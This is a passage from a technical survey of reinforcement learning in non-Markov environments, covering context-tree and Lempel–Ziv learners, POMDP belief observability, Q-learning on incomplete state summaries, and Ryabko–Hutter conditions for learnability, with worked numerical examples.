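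In an order-K environment with K within the depth limit, the excess log loss per step is of order log n/n after n steps. At a million steps, log n/n is about 0.000014, while the corresponding expression for active LZ, log log n/log n, is about 0.19. Ignoring constants, this is the improvement in prediction that Farias and colleagues had hoped for.

The guarantee for actions is weaker than the one for active LZ. Veness and colleagues prove that planning with a mixture over a countable set of environments reaches the best long-run average reward if each environment is order-K and has some policy that makes every possible window recur forever. But the add-1/2 rule averages over a continuous range of probabilities, so the mixture in their program is uncountable. They acknowledge that their argument for this learner "isn't completely rigorous", and suggest that a fine grid of probabilities would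 behave much the same. The theorem also assumes that the learner plans for its whole lifetime, whereas the tested version planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead and needed extra random exploration. The user must choose D in advance, and although a variant of context-tree weighting doesn't need D, its time per prediction grows with the length of the history in the worst case.

Veness and colleagues let each learner build a model while exploring, then switched exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. The new method, MC-AIXI-CTW, matched or beat active LZ and an older method, U-Tree, on all eight smaller test problems, which included mazes, noughts and crosses, and a simplified poker. Active LZ improved steadily but much more slowly than the other two. It couldn't run on noughts and crosses in reasonable time because it has to go through every possible observation at each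 step, and that game has 19,683.

The researchers who ran the comparison wrote their own implementation of active LZ and checked that it reproduced the published results. During learning, they had it choose random actions 95% of the time. Rates of 5%, 20% and 50% did slightly worse, which surprised them, although the theorem also calls for very heavy exploration.

Against the same biased rock-paper-scissors opponent, MC-AIXI-CTW reached the optimal reward of 0.25 a game after 10,000 games, using 5,000 simulated futures and 2.5 seconds of computing per move. A simpler planner that used the same model, but chose every simulated action after the first at random, reached 0.20. The difference was much larger in a game where the learner must listen for a tiger while seated, stand up, and then open one of two doors. The full planner averaged 3.97 in that game, and the simpler one averaged −0.97.

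A version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states was harder. The learner, which saw only its immediate surroundings, learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the method to handle real images or sound, because a tree large enough to predict them would need a prohibitive amount of data.

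### Later work and the question of unlimited memory

Later versions use a different kind of context. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) runs context-tree weighting on logical statements about the history instead of its most recent bits, so a relevant event from long ago can affect a forecast. The user still has to supply suitable statements, and the learner selects from them only at the start. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) allows new statements to be added during a run. Both methods make better use of background knowledge, but they still need a good set of features.

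For finite but unknown memory, a later proof gives a much better rate than the one for active LZ. In *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, Masoumian and Wright consider a repeated game against an opponent who remembers the last m rounds, where m is unknown but below a known limit M. Their algorithm runs a separate learner for each possible memory length, drops those whose results fall short of their guarantees, and favours the remaining one with the smallest regret bound. Its total regret over T rounds grows like √T, so its regret per round falls like 1/√T, compared with a power of 1/log T for active LZ.

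However, the constant is large. Ignoring a factor of M and logarithms, it is the cube of the constant for a learner who knows m. In a game with three moves, m = 2, M = 8 and a span of 1, the bound is about 0.03 per game after 10¹² games. Masoumian and Wright also prove that an exponential dependence on m is unavoidable. Their method requires the limit M in advance, but active LZ does not.

Farias and colleagues proposed extending their analysis to environments with unlimited memory, such as those where the influence of the past fades with time or the true state is hidden. No such extension of their theorem appears to have been published. Weissman, Farias's co-author, returned to Lempel–Ziv prediction in 2024 with Sagan, but their work treats sequences that predictions do not influence.

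In the closest recent result, Kim and Lee's learner forecasts its own future reward directly and picks the action with the highest forecast, except when it explores. Their proof assumes a grain of truth about the distribution of the learner's future rewards instead of a finite K. Because the exploration rate stays constant, the learner is guaranteed only to come within a chosen margin of the optimum, whereas the average cost of active LZ converges to the optimum.

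The original proof is hard to extend to unlimited memory because any context, however long, can still be too short, so its counts may drift whenever the learner improves its policy.

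## What happens when no finite window of history is enough?

A window of recent steps can be too short even in a very small environment. Suppose a closed box contains a switch that is either up or down. The learner can wait, which leaves the switch alone, or press a button, which flips it. After each action, a light indicates the switch's position, but it is wrong a quarter of the time. The switch is equally likely to start up or down.

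Because the learner remembers its own presses, it can use every old report as evidence of the switch's current position. For example, a report of "up" followed by one press is evidence that the switch is now down. Each report multiplies the odds of the current position it supports by 0.75/0.25 = 3, however old it is. The probability of the next report therefore depends on the whole history, and no K satisfies the order-K condition.

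If the switch is up with probability b and the learner waits, the next report is "up" with probability 0.25 + 0.5b. If the learner looks only at the last five reports, three of which were "up", and pressed nothing in between, the odds are 3 to 1 that the switch is up, so b is 0.75 and the forecast is 0.625. A learner with a long record would be almost certain of the position, and its forecast would be close to 0.75 or 0.25. On average, a learner that uses five reports assigns a probability of 0.16 to the wrong position. This falls to 0.065 with ten reports and 0.012 with twenty.

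When a window is too short, the frequencies of what follows it depend on the learner's policy. If the learner has been pressing at random, another "up" follows the window just described 62.5% of the time. If it has been using its full record to keep the switch up, another "up" follows about 75% of the time.

### Hidden states and beliefs

The box is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, with a hidden state x. After action a, the next hidden state is x′ with probability T(x′ | x, a), and the learner then sees an observation y with probability O(y | x′). The hidden state satisfies the Markov assumption, but the observations need not.

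The belief state b lists the probability of each hidden state given the history so far. After action a and observation y, the new belief is

b′(x′) = O(y | x′) Σ T(x′ | x, a) b(x) ÷ (the same expression added up over all x′)

where the sum runs over all x. If the switch is up with probability 0.75 and the learner presses, the probability falls to 0.25. If the light then reports "up", it rises to 0.5.

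Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, note that there is always an optimal policy that depends on the history only through the belief. The belief evolves as a Markov process, but it can take infinitely many values, so a learner cannot simply count what follows each one. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that computing an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard even when T and O are known. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

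### When a short window is nearly enough

Old observations can lose their influence because the hidden state keeps changing at random, which makes old evidence obsolete, or because new observations are informative enough to outweigh the old ones. Most earlier results assumed random change. Golowich and colleagues object that this assumption has to hold under every policy, which is usually unreasonable, and they rely on informative observations instead.

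Their condition, γ-observability, compares any two beliefs b and b′:

difference between the predicted observations ≥ γ × difference between b and b′

Both differences are sums of absolute differences in probability. The box has γ = 1/2, because changing the probability of "up" by 0.1 changes the probability of an "up" report by 0.05.

Now take a second forecaster who knows nothing about the history before the last t steps and starts from a uniform belief over the S hidden states. Golowich and colleagues prove that after t steps,

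expected difference between the two beliefs ≤ S (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ

A window of order log(1/ε)/γ⁴ is enough to bring the difference down to ε, ignoring factors of log S. A window of order log²(1/ε)/γ² is also enough, and its dependence on γ is the best possible. For the box, the bound is 2 × (15/16)ᵗ, which falls below 0.02 after 72 steps, though the actual difference is about 0.024 after only 20. Even these short windows allow many possible histories. With two actions and two observations, there are about 10¹² windows of 20 steps and 10⁴³ of 72.

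The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true belief and the approximate one. Actions cannot increase this divergence, and each observation lowers it on average by the divergence between the two beliefs' predictions of that observation. Observability keeps this reduction above zero as long as the beliefs differ. This argument gives a window of order 1/(γ²ε), which is too long for planning because the error allowed at each step shrinks as the planning horizon grows. A finer analysis of how much the divergence varies gives a window length that is logarithmic in 1/ε.

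A policy that uses only such a window can therefore be nearly optimal. Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm that computes one in quasipolynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. They also prove that, under a standard conjecture about computation, no polynomial-time method exists. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses the same contraction of beliefs for learners that do not know T and O in advance.

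Observability is a strong condition. It requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and it can fail even when every two states produce observations with different probabilities. Suppose one state always shows 0, another always shows 1, and a third shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner certain it is in the third state makes the same forecast as one split evenly between the other two.

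The T-maze, a standard test described in *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026), fails the condition completely. A learner sees a sign reading "up" or "down", walks down a featureless corridor, and must then turn in that direction. If the corridor is longer than the window, the learner has to guess. Almost all its forecasts can still be correct, since nearly every step shows more corridor. Sharan and colleagues proved in 2018 that a short window gives nearly accurate forecasts on average for every hidden Markov model with finitely many states, observable or not, but good average forecasts do not tell the learner which way to turn.

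### Q-learning on an incomplete summary

A learner can also ignore the problem and apply a Markov method to whatever summary it has. The usual choice is Q-learning, which keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This number estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the learner updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + β max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

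where the maximum is over the next action a′, β is the discount factor and η is a step size that shrinks over time. In a finite Markov decision process, Q converges to the optimal values under any exploration policy that keeps trying every action in every state, provided the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

This independence from the exploration policy disappears if s is an incomplete summary, because each value of s then groups several situations together, as a window that is too short does.

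The following example of this effect is adapted from Eberhard and colleagues, with rewards added. At junction A, a robot can turn into a corridor with reward 1 or go on to junction B. At B, it can turn into a corridor with reward −2 or go home with reward 0. The robot can tell the junctions apart, but the two corridors look identical. Suppose that while exploring, it declines the corridor at each junction with probability δ. It then enters the first corridor with probability 1 − δ and the second with probability δ(1 − δ), so the average reward per corridor visit is (1 − 2δ)/(1 + δ).

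With δ = 0.2 this average is 0.5, and the robot learns to turn at once, which earns 1. With δ = 0.8 it is −0.33, and the robot learns to go home, which earns 0. In both cases the robot keeps trying every action forever, so more data would not change the result. A robot that follows either learned policy with a few random deviations keeps δ on the same side of 1/2, and so keeps the same estimate of the value of corridors.

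### What the estimates converge to

Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, describes the limit in general. The results cover learners that estimate values as a weighted sum of features,

V(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ_d φ_d(s)

The simpler task is policy evaluation, which estimates the discounted cost of a fixed policy. After a cost c and a move from s to s′, each weight changes by

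η φᵢ(s) [ c + βV(s′) − V(s) ]

The states and costs may depend on the entire past. Kara assumes that averages along a single run converge with probability 1 to fixed limits, and that the influence of the past on expected future values fades fast enough. If the features are also bounded and linearly independent, and the step sizes shrink suitably, the weights converge with probability 1.

The limit is defined by an artificial Markov process that Kara calls the stationary regime MDP. For each s and a, its cost and transition probabilities are the long-run averages of the real ones, and they depend on the policy that produced the data. The estimate V is the fixed point of applying one step of the Bellman equation for this averaged process and then projecting the result onto the closest weighted sum of features. In the robot's case, the averaged process has a single corridor with a reward of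 (1 − 2δ)/(1 + δ).

For Q-learning, Kara finds that convergence can fail with general features, as it can for Markov data. The update assumes that the learner will choose the best-looking action next, but the data come from the exploration policy, and this mismatch can make errors grow. There are three exceptions:

- The costs and transition probabilities of the averaged process are exactly linear in the features.
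- The exploration policy stays close to the best-looking actions, in a sense that becomes stricter as β approaches 1.
- Each feature marks one cell of a grid, so that the algorithm reduces to a table of Q-values.

Tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the averaged process. Kara takes this result from *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023).

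How well such a learner does in the real environment is a separate question, which Kara answers only for POMDPs where the learner uses a window of recent steps as its state. Let L be the largest expected difference between the true belief and the belief computed from the window with a fixed starting guess. With finitely many observations and costs of at most 1, the learned policy's expected cost exceeds the optimum by at most 2L/(1 − β)². With β = 0.9 and L = 0.01, this bound is 2, while the highest possible cost is 10. Reducing the bound to 0.1 requires L = 0.0005. In the box, this would take a window of roughly 40 steps, and there are about 10²⁴ possible windows of that length. The theorem also requires the switch to sometimes flip by itself, since otherwise a policy of always waiting would leave it wherever it started. The paper reports no experiments.

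### When the averages do not matter

An incomplete summary of the history can still be good enough for choosing actions. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) considers any rule that maps histories h to finitely many states s, in an environment that need not be Markov or stationary. He requires Q*(h, a), the best expected discounted reward after history h and action a, to be at least approximately the same for all histories that share a state. Those histories may still differ in what they imply about the next state.

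Suppose the values agree exactly, so that Q*(h, a) = q(s, a). For each history, the Bellman equation gives

q(s, a) = the expected value of r′ + β max q(s′, a′) given h and a

Taking a weighted average over the histories in s leaves the left side unchanged and turns the right side into that of the Bellman equation for an averaged Markov process. So q solves that equation whatever the weights are, and the exploration policy no longer affects the answer. The robot example doesn't meet this condition because its two corridors have different values.

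According to Eberhard and colleagues, Majeed and Hutter proved in 2018 that Q-learning converges to the optimal policy under the exact condition. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with simulations. In one, with learning curves averaged over 50 runs, a process with infinitely many underlying states is reduced to three states that are not Markov.

If the values agree only to within ε, the resulting policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − β)². Hutter uses this to bound the number of states that any environment needs, by grouping histories whose optimal values are nearly equal. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and β = 0.9, four million states are enough to keep the loss to at most 1 out of a possible 10, however complicated the environment is. But the grouping depends on the optimal values, which the learner is trying to find.

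### Committing to an action

Eberhard and colleagues show that equal values are not always necessary. They study finite environments that run in episodes, where each hidden state always produces the same observation. They look for the best reactive policy, one that depends only on the current observation. Finding the best such policy is NP-complete in general, so an efficient method probably needs some assumption about the environment.

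In their main example, the learner starts next to a corridor of k cells that all look alike. Leaving to the left ends the episode with a reward of −1. Each step into or along the corridor gives a reward of −1, and the far exit gives k, so walking straight through gives a total of 0. The remaining reward is 1 from the first cell and k from the last, so the observation "corridor" has no single value.

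But one number leads to the right decisions, namely the value of the cell where the learner enters. On an uninterrupted walk, one step in k leaves the corridor, so the averaged value v satisfies

v = ((k − 1)/k)(v − 1) + (1/k)k

which gives v = 1, the value of the first cell. By contrast, the average value over all cells is 5.5 when k = 10. If leaving to the left paid +1, a learner that used 5.5 would wrongly enter the corridor, while one that used 1 would correctly leave.

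Ordinary Q-learning chooses a new action at every step. While exploring, it moves back and forth and takes more steps to reach each exit, so it undervalues going right. Committed Q-learning changes one line of the algorithm so that the learner picks an action when the observation changes and repeats it until the observation changes again. In simulations with 1,000 random seeds, the committed version quickly found the optimal policy, while ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors. Both explored in 10% of their choices at first and 1% after 1,000 steps.

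An environment is quasi-Markov if, each time the learner enters a group of states that look alike, the hidden state it enters has the same distribution regardless of what came before. The observations then have the Markov property when they change, but not in between. Eberhard and colleagues prove that in such an environment, an optimal policy for the corresponding averaged process is also a best reactive policy for the real environment.

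Many environments have several entrances to the same group, and for these the paper introduces rewire-robustness. A rewiring changes which entrance each route leads to, or mixes the entrances, but changes nothing inside the group. The environment is rewire-robust if every best reactive policy of every rewiring is also best in the original. This condition is strictly weaker than requiring equal optimal values.

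Committed Q-learning converges with probability 1 if every policy eventually ends the episode, exploration tries every option, and the step sizes shrink like 1/t. If the environment is rewire-robust, the resulting policy is a best reactive policy. The environment of the robot with two corridors is not rewire-robust, because swapping the corridors changes the best policy. In that environment, committing to an action does not remove the dependence on δ.

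A reactive policy cannot solve the T-maze, but storing the sign alongside the current observation turns the maze into a rewire-robust environment. For a long corridor, this takes far less memory than a window that reaches back to the sign, but someone has to know in advance to keep the first observation.

### Learning what to remember

Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Adaptive Agent Design*, let the learner search for a memory rule. The learner has a finite set of internal states, and a rule with adjustable parameters gives the probability of the next internal state from the current one, the action and the new observation. The method alternates between two steps:

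1. For a given memory rule, it runs a version of Q-learning on recorded data from a fixed exploration policy.
2. It tries the resulting policy in the real environment, measures the reward, and adjusts the memory rule.

The Q-learning is "soft", meaning that it replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation and chooses actions with higher estimated values more often, but not always. A temperature τ controls the smoothing. The Q-values converge with probability 1, even if the environment has unlimited memory, provided the data are stationary and ergodic for every memory rule and include every pair of internal state and action. As in Kara's theorem, the limit is the solution of an averaged process that depends on the exploration policy and the memory rule.

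Velicheti and colleagues identify two reasons this solution can fall short of the optimum. The loss from smoothing is at most τ log(number of actions)/(1 − β), which is 0.11 for three actions, τ = 0.01 and β = 0.9. The more serious loss comes from the information the memory rule leaves out, and they note that a general non-Markovian environment has too little structure to bound it.

The guarantees for the search assume a POMDP. A local method, which compares the rewards of two nearby rules, approaches a point where small changes no longer help. After n rounds, the average squared slope is of order 1/√n. Bayesian optimization, which fits a smooth surface to all past results to decide what to try next, converges to the best mixture of a given list of memory rules. That mixture may still be far from the best possible policy.

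In the experiment, the environment shows one of three targets, then only blank observations, and finally requires the matching action. With two internal states and three basic memory rules, Bayesian optimization reached a reward of 0.474, the same as an exhaustive search over a grid. The local method got stuck at 0.191. Replacing the basic rules with random ones reduced the best reward to −0.453, so the method depends heavily on a good list of rules. Three internal states, one per target, were enough, and adding more did not help.

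Other differences were small. Three identical copies of one rule reached 0.462, so mixing different rules added little. Exploration that chose one action 90% of the time gave 0.448, compared with 0.489 for uniform exploration. But 0.489 is higher than the supposed maximum of 0.474, so differences of this size may be mostly noise if the set-up was otherwise the same.

### Convergence and optimality

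| Result | What it reaches | What makes the policy optimal or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Kara, Q-learning with a table | The optimum of an averaged process | A POMDP in which a recent window nearly determines the belief |
| Hutter, grouping of histories | The optimum of an averaged process | Nearly equal optimal values within each group |
| Eberhard and colleagues, Committed Q-learning | The optimum of an averaged process | Rewire-robustness, for the best reactive policy only |
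| Velicheti and colleagues, soft Q-learning | The smoothed optimum of an averaged process | A POMDP and a memory rule whose errors fade quickly |

A learner that summarizes its history needs little more than ergodic data and continued exploration to converge. The policy it learns is optimal only if the summary preserves everything relevant to choosing an action. Whether it does depends on the environment, which the learner does not know.

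The learning results also rule out permanent damage, either by assuming ergodic data or by giving the learner a fresh start after each episode. In a single run with unlimited memory, the learner needs some other assurance that it can recover from its mistakes.

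## Which environments can be learned without any Markov assumption?

A permanent mistake can make a learner fail even when it has only two environments to consider. Suppose the learner's first action opens one of two doors, and it can never go back. Every later reward is 1 behind the good door and 0 behind the other. The good door is the left one in the first environment and the right one in the second. Hutter calls this example "HeavenHell".

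A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if it reaches the best possible long-run average reward, with probability 1, in every environment of the class. Here the best average is 1 in both environments. A policy that opens the left door with probability p reaches this average with probability p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. These probabilities cannot both be 1, so no policy is self-optimizing for this class. The Markov assumption doesn't help, because each environment is already a three-state Markov decision process.

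Passive sources have no traps, since a wrong forecast affects only the loss on that forecast. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, point out that Solomonoff's method can predict any countable class of sources, but some countable classes of environments are impossible to learn. In their 2008 paper, they look for conditions that rule out traps while still letting the environment depend on its entire past.

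### Recoverable environments

The running average of the rewards may never settle down, so Ryabko and Hutter work with two limits:

upper average = lim sup (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m

lower average = lim inf (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m

The upper average is the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, and the lower average is the lowest such level. If phases of reward 1 alternate with phases of reward 0, and each phase is twice as long as the one before, the upper average is 2/3 and the lower average is 1/3.

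An environment is recoverable if it meets two conditions:

- Some policy has an upper average equal to a constant V̄* with probability 1, and no policy has a higher one.
- After every history h that the environment can produce, there is a policy p for which P(upper average of p = V̄* | h) = 1.

The policy p may use full knowledge of the environment, so the definition concerns what is still possible after h, even if the learner does not know how to achieve it. The learner must be able to regain the same level of reward, but it need not be able to undo its actions or return to an earlier state. The two-door environments are not recoverable, and neither is the environment of the delivery robot that can destroy itself.

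### Value-stable environments

Recoverability puts no limit on how long a recovery takes. The stronger condition, value-stability, does. It requires that some policy has a long-run average equal to a constant V* with probability 1, and that no policy has a higher upper average. In addition, for every step k and every history h before that step, there must be a policy such that, for all n and all ε > 0,

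P( R*(k, n) − R(k, n) > d(k, ε) + nε | h ) ≤ φ(n, ε)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- R(k, n) is the total reward that this policy collects from step k to step k + n.
- R*(k, n) is the sum of a fixed series of benchmark numbers over the same steps. One can think of them as the expected rewards of a learner that has acted optimally from the start. Their average tends to V*.
- d(k, ε) is the recovery cost, which is the shortfall allowed because of what happened before step k. It must grow more slowly than k, so that d(k, ε)/k tends to zero.
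- nε allows for a small further shortfall at each step.
- φ(n, ε) limits the probability of falling further behind than this. Its sum over all n must be finite for each ε, and the same φ must work after every history.

Ryabko and Hutter explain the condition by comparing a person who has made k bad choices and then finds out how the environment works with one who has acted optimally throughout. Suppose d(k, ε) is √k and the first person has made 10,000 bad choices. Over the next 100,000 steps, with ε = 0.001, the first person should earn at most √10,000 + 0.001 × 100,000 = 200 fewer units of reward than the second, except with probability φ(100,000, 0.001). The reward lost in the first 10,000 steps doesn't count, because it has no effect on the long-run average.

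### Two theorems and an algorithm

Ryabko and Hutter prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. Every countable class of recoverable environments has a policy that achieves the best possible upper average reward in each of them. This policy's average comes arbitrarily close to the best one again and again, but may fall far below it in between.

The self-optimizing policy is easiest to follow when the environments are deterministic. The learner has a numbered list of candidates and proceeds as follows:

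1. It adopts the first candidate that fits the history as its hypothesis, and follows that candidate's best policy until the average reward is within a small margin of what the candidate promises.
2. It picks the first remaining candidate that promises a higher average, and tries out that candidate's best policy.
3. If the promised reward fails to appear, it discards this rival and later tries the next one.
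4. If the reward does appear, it returns to its hypothesis, gets closer to the average promised there, and then tests the same rival again with a smaller margin. No policy can keep beating the hypothesis's own best average if the hypothesis is true, so after finitely many rounds the history contradicts one of the two.
5. If the history contradicts the hypothesis, the learner adopts the first candidate that still fits.

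Suppose the list has three candidates, whose highest achievable average rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and the third is true. The learner earns 0.5 with the first candidate's policy. It then tries the second candidate's policy, doesn't get 0.8, and discards that candidate. The third candidate's policy earns 0.6 each time the learner tries it, which eventually refutes the first candidate. The learner then adopts the third as its hypothesis, and no remaining candidate offers a higher average.

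Only finitely many candidates come before the true one, so the learner eventually settles permanently on the true environment, or one that the data cannot distinguish from it, as its hypothesis. But an infinite list may contain endless rivals that would offer higher reward, in which case the trials never end. They must therefore take up a shrinking share of the time, which depends on the limit on reward lost during recovery. When a trial starts at step k, the learner may need time to recover from its earlier actions even if the rival is the true environment, so it cannot reject the rival until the shortfall exceeds d(k, ε).

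Suppose the expected reward under the rival is 1 per step and d(k, ε) = √k. A trial that starts at step 1,000,000 and yields no reward then ends after slightly more than 1,000 steps. That is about 0.1% of the learner's time so far, and returning to the hypothesis loses a similarly small amount of reward. With d(k, ε) = k, the same trial would last about a million steps and halve the learner's average reward.

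In a random environment, a single history rarely rules out a candidate outright, so the learner divides the probability that the candidate gives to the history by the probability that a mixture of all candidates gives to it. For the true environment, this ratio stays above some positive number with probability 1, while it tends to zero for a candidate that keeps conflicting with the data. The learner excludes candidates whose ratio is below a threshold, which starts at 1/2 and halves whenever the learner's current hypothesis is excluded. If the true environment is excluded early by chance, the learner readmits it once the threshold falls below its ratio.

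The policy for recoverable environments is simpler. It cycles through the list, following each candidate's best policy until its average reward is close to what that candidate predicts or it has found strong evidence against the candidate. It returns to every candidate infinitely often, including the true environment. Recovery may then take very long, but the delay doesn't matter because only the upper average counts.

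### Environments that meet the conditions

Passive prediction is value-stable if the learner receives a reward of 1 when its probabilities are correct to within a fixed precision and 0 otherwise. A learner that identifies the true source can give correct answers from the next step on, so d(k, ε) = 1 is enough.

Every finite ergodic Markov decision process is also value-stable. Ryabko and Hutter call a process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The learner can then get from any state to any other in finite expected time, so it can return to the states where the best policy operates and follow that policy from there. The recovery loss d can be zero, because the chance that the return takes more than a small share of the next n steps falls exponentially with n, and the terms nε and φ(n, ε) already allow for this.

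The condition also covers environments that no finite window can describe. An ergodic process with finitely many hidden states is value-stable if every possible reward has a positive probability in every state and after every action. The box with the hidden switch is an example if the learner earns 1 when the light shows "up" and 0 otherwise. The learner can easily correct a misplaced switch, although it may need its whole history to tell where the switch is.

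To show that learning doesn't require finitely many states either, Ryabko and Hutter construct an environment with infinitely many slot machines, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Machine i pays 1 with a fixed probability δᵢ and otherwise pays nothing. The learner starts at machine 0 and can play the current machine, move up by one, or move down. Moving earns nothing.

Suppose machine i pays with probability 1 − 1/(i + 2), so the first few machines pay with probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The best long-run average is 1, but no single machine pays that much. An optimal learner has to keep moving to higher-numbered machines forever, but slowly enough that the moves barely reduce its average reward. Ryabko and Hutter show that, whatever the probabilities, an optimal learner never has to be above machine √t at step t.

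In the first version of the ladder, moving down takes the learner straight back to machine 0. After any k steps, however badly chosen, it can return to the bottom in one step and climb to where an optimal learner would be in at most √k more. After 10,000 steps, for example, recovery takes at most 101 steps. The ladder is value-stable because recovery takes only about √k steps.

In the second version, moving down lowers the learner by only one machine. Let machine 0 always pay and the others never pay. A learner that has climbed for k steps then needs k steps to come back, so this ladder is recoverable but not value-stable. If the learner plays machine 0 for 1,000 steps, climbs for 1,000 and returns, its average is 1/3. If it then stays at machine 0, the average rises above 0.99 by step 300,000. But if it keeps making climbs as long as all the time before them, its average will fall to 1/3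 or lower by the end of each return.

### Why the recovery cost must grow more slowly than k

Ryabko and Hutter also give a countable class in which the recovery cost grows in proportion to k and no policy is self-optimizing. The learner has two actions, a and b, and receives only rewards. In environment 0, action a always pays 1 and action b always pays 0. In environment s, for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, action a also pays 1, but b pays 2 if both of the following are true:

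- The learner has used a at least s times.
- Its longest unbroken run of b is longer than the total number of times it has used a.

Otherwise b pays 0.

In environment s, the best long-run average reward is 2. The learner can reach it by taking action a s times and then action b forever, because b starts to give rewards after its first s uses. The learner can always recover from past mistakes with a long enough run of b, but after k uses of a, the first k uses of b give no reward.

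Until b first gives a reward, all these environments give the same rewards. Suppose a policy is optimal in every environment from 1 onwards, and the true environment is 0. For every s, the policy must at some point use a at least s times and then use b more times in a row than it has used a so far. Otherwise it would miss the reward of 2 in environment s. At the end of each such run, more than half of the policy's actions so far have been b, which gave no reward. For example, after 1,000 uses of a, a run of 1,001 uses of b brings the average below 0.5. These runs must recur forever, so the policy's lower average in environment 0 is at most 1/2, when it could have been 1.

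A policy with the best upper average exists, since all these environments are recoverable. After the failed test, the learner can use *a* another million times, which brings its average back to 0.999. The next test takes just over a million uses of *b* and halves the average again.

The same class shows that the probability bound φ must hold uniformly over histories. If φ may depend on the history, one can set the recovery cost to zero and account for the delay in φ instead, and the first theorem then fails.

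### How far the conditions reach

Value-stability is sufficient for learning but not necessary. If one removes environment 0 from the class above, none of the remaining environments is value-stable, yet a self-optimizing policy exists. The learner runs longer and longer tests of b until b gives a reward, which is certain to happen eventually, and then uses b forever.

Both definitions also require the best average to be a constant. Suppose a source secretly picks either a fair coin or one that lands heads 90% of the time, and the learner earns 1 for each correct guess. The best average is 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the coin, so neither definition applies, even though this source is easy to learn. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) note that every countable class of passive environments is learnable. They take this as a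 sign that the uniform bound may be needed only for past actions, not past observations.

For environments with traps, the 2008 paper sets a weaker goal, which is to achieve at least the environment's worst-case value. This is the lowest level to which any history can reduce the best attainable average reward. For a countable class that satisfies a matching version of value-stability, one policy achieves this goal in every environment in the class. In the two-door example, the worst-case value is 0, so the guarantee is trivial. If the bad door instead led to a room where a learner could learn to earn 0.4 per step, the policy would average at least 0.4 per step whichever door it opened.

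The requirement that the class be countable is a more serious limit. For example, each infinite binary sequence defines an environment that gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next symbol. All these environments are value-stable, because anyone who knows the sequence can guess correctly from the next step on. But for any deterministic policy there is a sequence that differs from its guess at every step, so no policy is self-optimizing for the whole class.

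Countable classes can be very large. The class of all computable environments is countable, but it includes the two doors, so the theorem applies only to its value-stable members. A countable class leaves out most members of any family with continuous parameters, such as all ergodic Markov decision processes with a given number of states. Self-optimizing policies exist for that whole family, so some uncountable classes are learnable. In 2008 Ryabko and Hutter thought the main open problem was perhaps to find out when the countability requirement can be dropped.

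### Rates, and classes that are not countable

The theorems give no rate of convergence, and Arora and colleagues add that the algorithm is intractable. Some slowness is unavoidable even without traps. In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of N actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the others give 0. For any deterministic learner, some choice of the rewarded action makes its first N − 1 attempts fail. If the action is a 20-bit code, the learner can fail about a million times. In passive prediction, Solomonoff's mixture has at most 20 bits of total excess loss on a source that takes 20 bits to describe, whereas in an active environment the number of mistakes can grow exponentially with the length of the description.

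Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a rate by changing the goal. They discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, and count the steps at which the learner's expected future reward is more than ε below the best still attainable from its current history. For a list of N arbitrary environments, their algorithm keeps this number, with high probability, to the order of

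N / (ε²(1 − γ)³)

times logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than such factors.

The algorithm finds the policy and the pair of remaining environments for which the predicted rewards differ most. If they differ by more than ε/4, it follows this policy for a fixed number of steps and compares the actual reward with both predictions. Otherwise, each candidate policy has nearly the same value in all remaining environments, and the algorithm follows the policy that is best in the first of them. It discards an environment when that environment's accumulated prediction errors become too large to be due to chance. It tests total rewards instead of counting what follows each history because no history occurs twice.

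With 100 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the expression above gives ten million steps. Including the constant from the proof raises this to more than 600 billion, not counting the logarithms.

The result extends to uncountable classes that are compact. Roughly, a class is compact if, for every margin, some finite selection of its environments approximates all the others to within that margin. The size of the smallest such selection replaces N. For instance, all pairs of slot machines with fixed unknown chances form a compact class. If a class is not compact, there is in general no finite bound.

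This covers environments with traps, but only because the learner is compared with the best result still possible after its past actions. A learner that has opened the wrong door can no longer earn anything, so every later action counts as optimal. The two-door problem therefore adds at most one step to the count, even if the learner never earns anything.

### Optimistic universal learning

*Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* starts instead from the question of when learning is possible at all. In its setting, the learner sees an input xₜ, predicts a value yₜ, and may then see the correct value, which is an unknown function of the input. Learning is possible for a process of inputs if some learner's average error tends to zero whatever the function is. It is impossible for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, because an arbitrary function's earlier values give no information about the next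 one. Learning can still be possible when inputs never repeat, for example when they are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

A learner is optimistically universal if it succeeds on every process on which any learner could succeed. It relies only on the assumption that the task is possible. Hanneke, who introduced the idea, also argued that no statistical test can reliably confirm this assumption.

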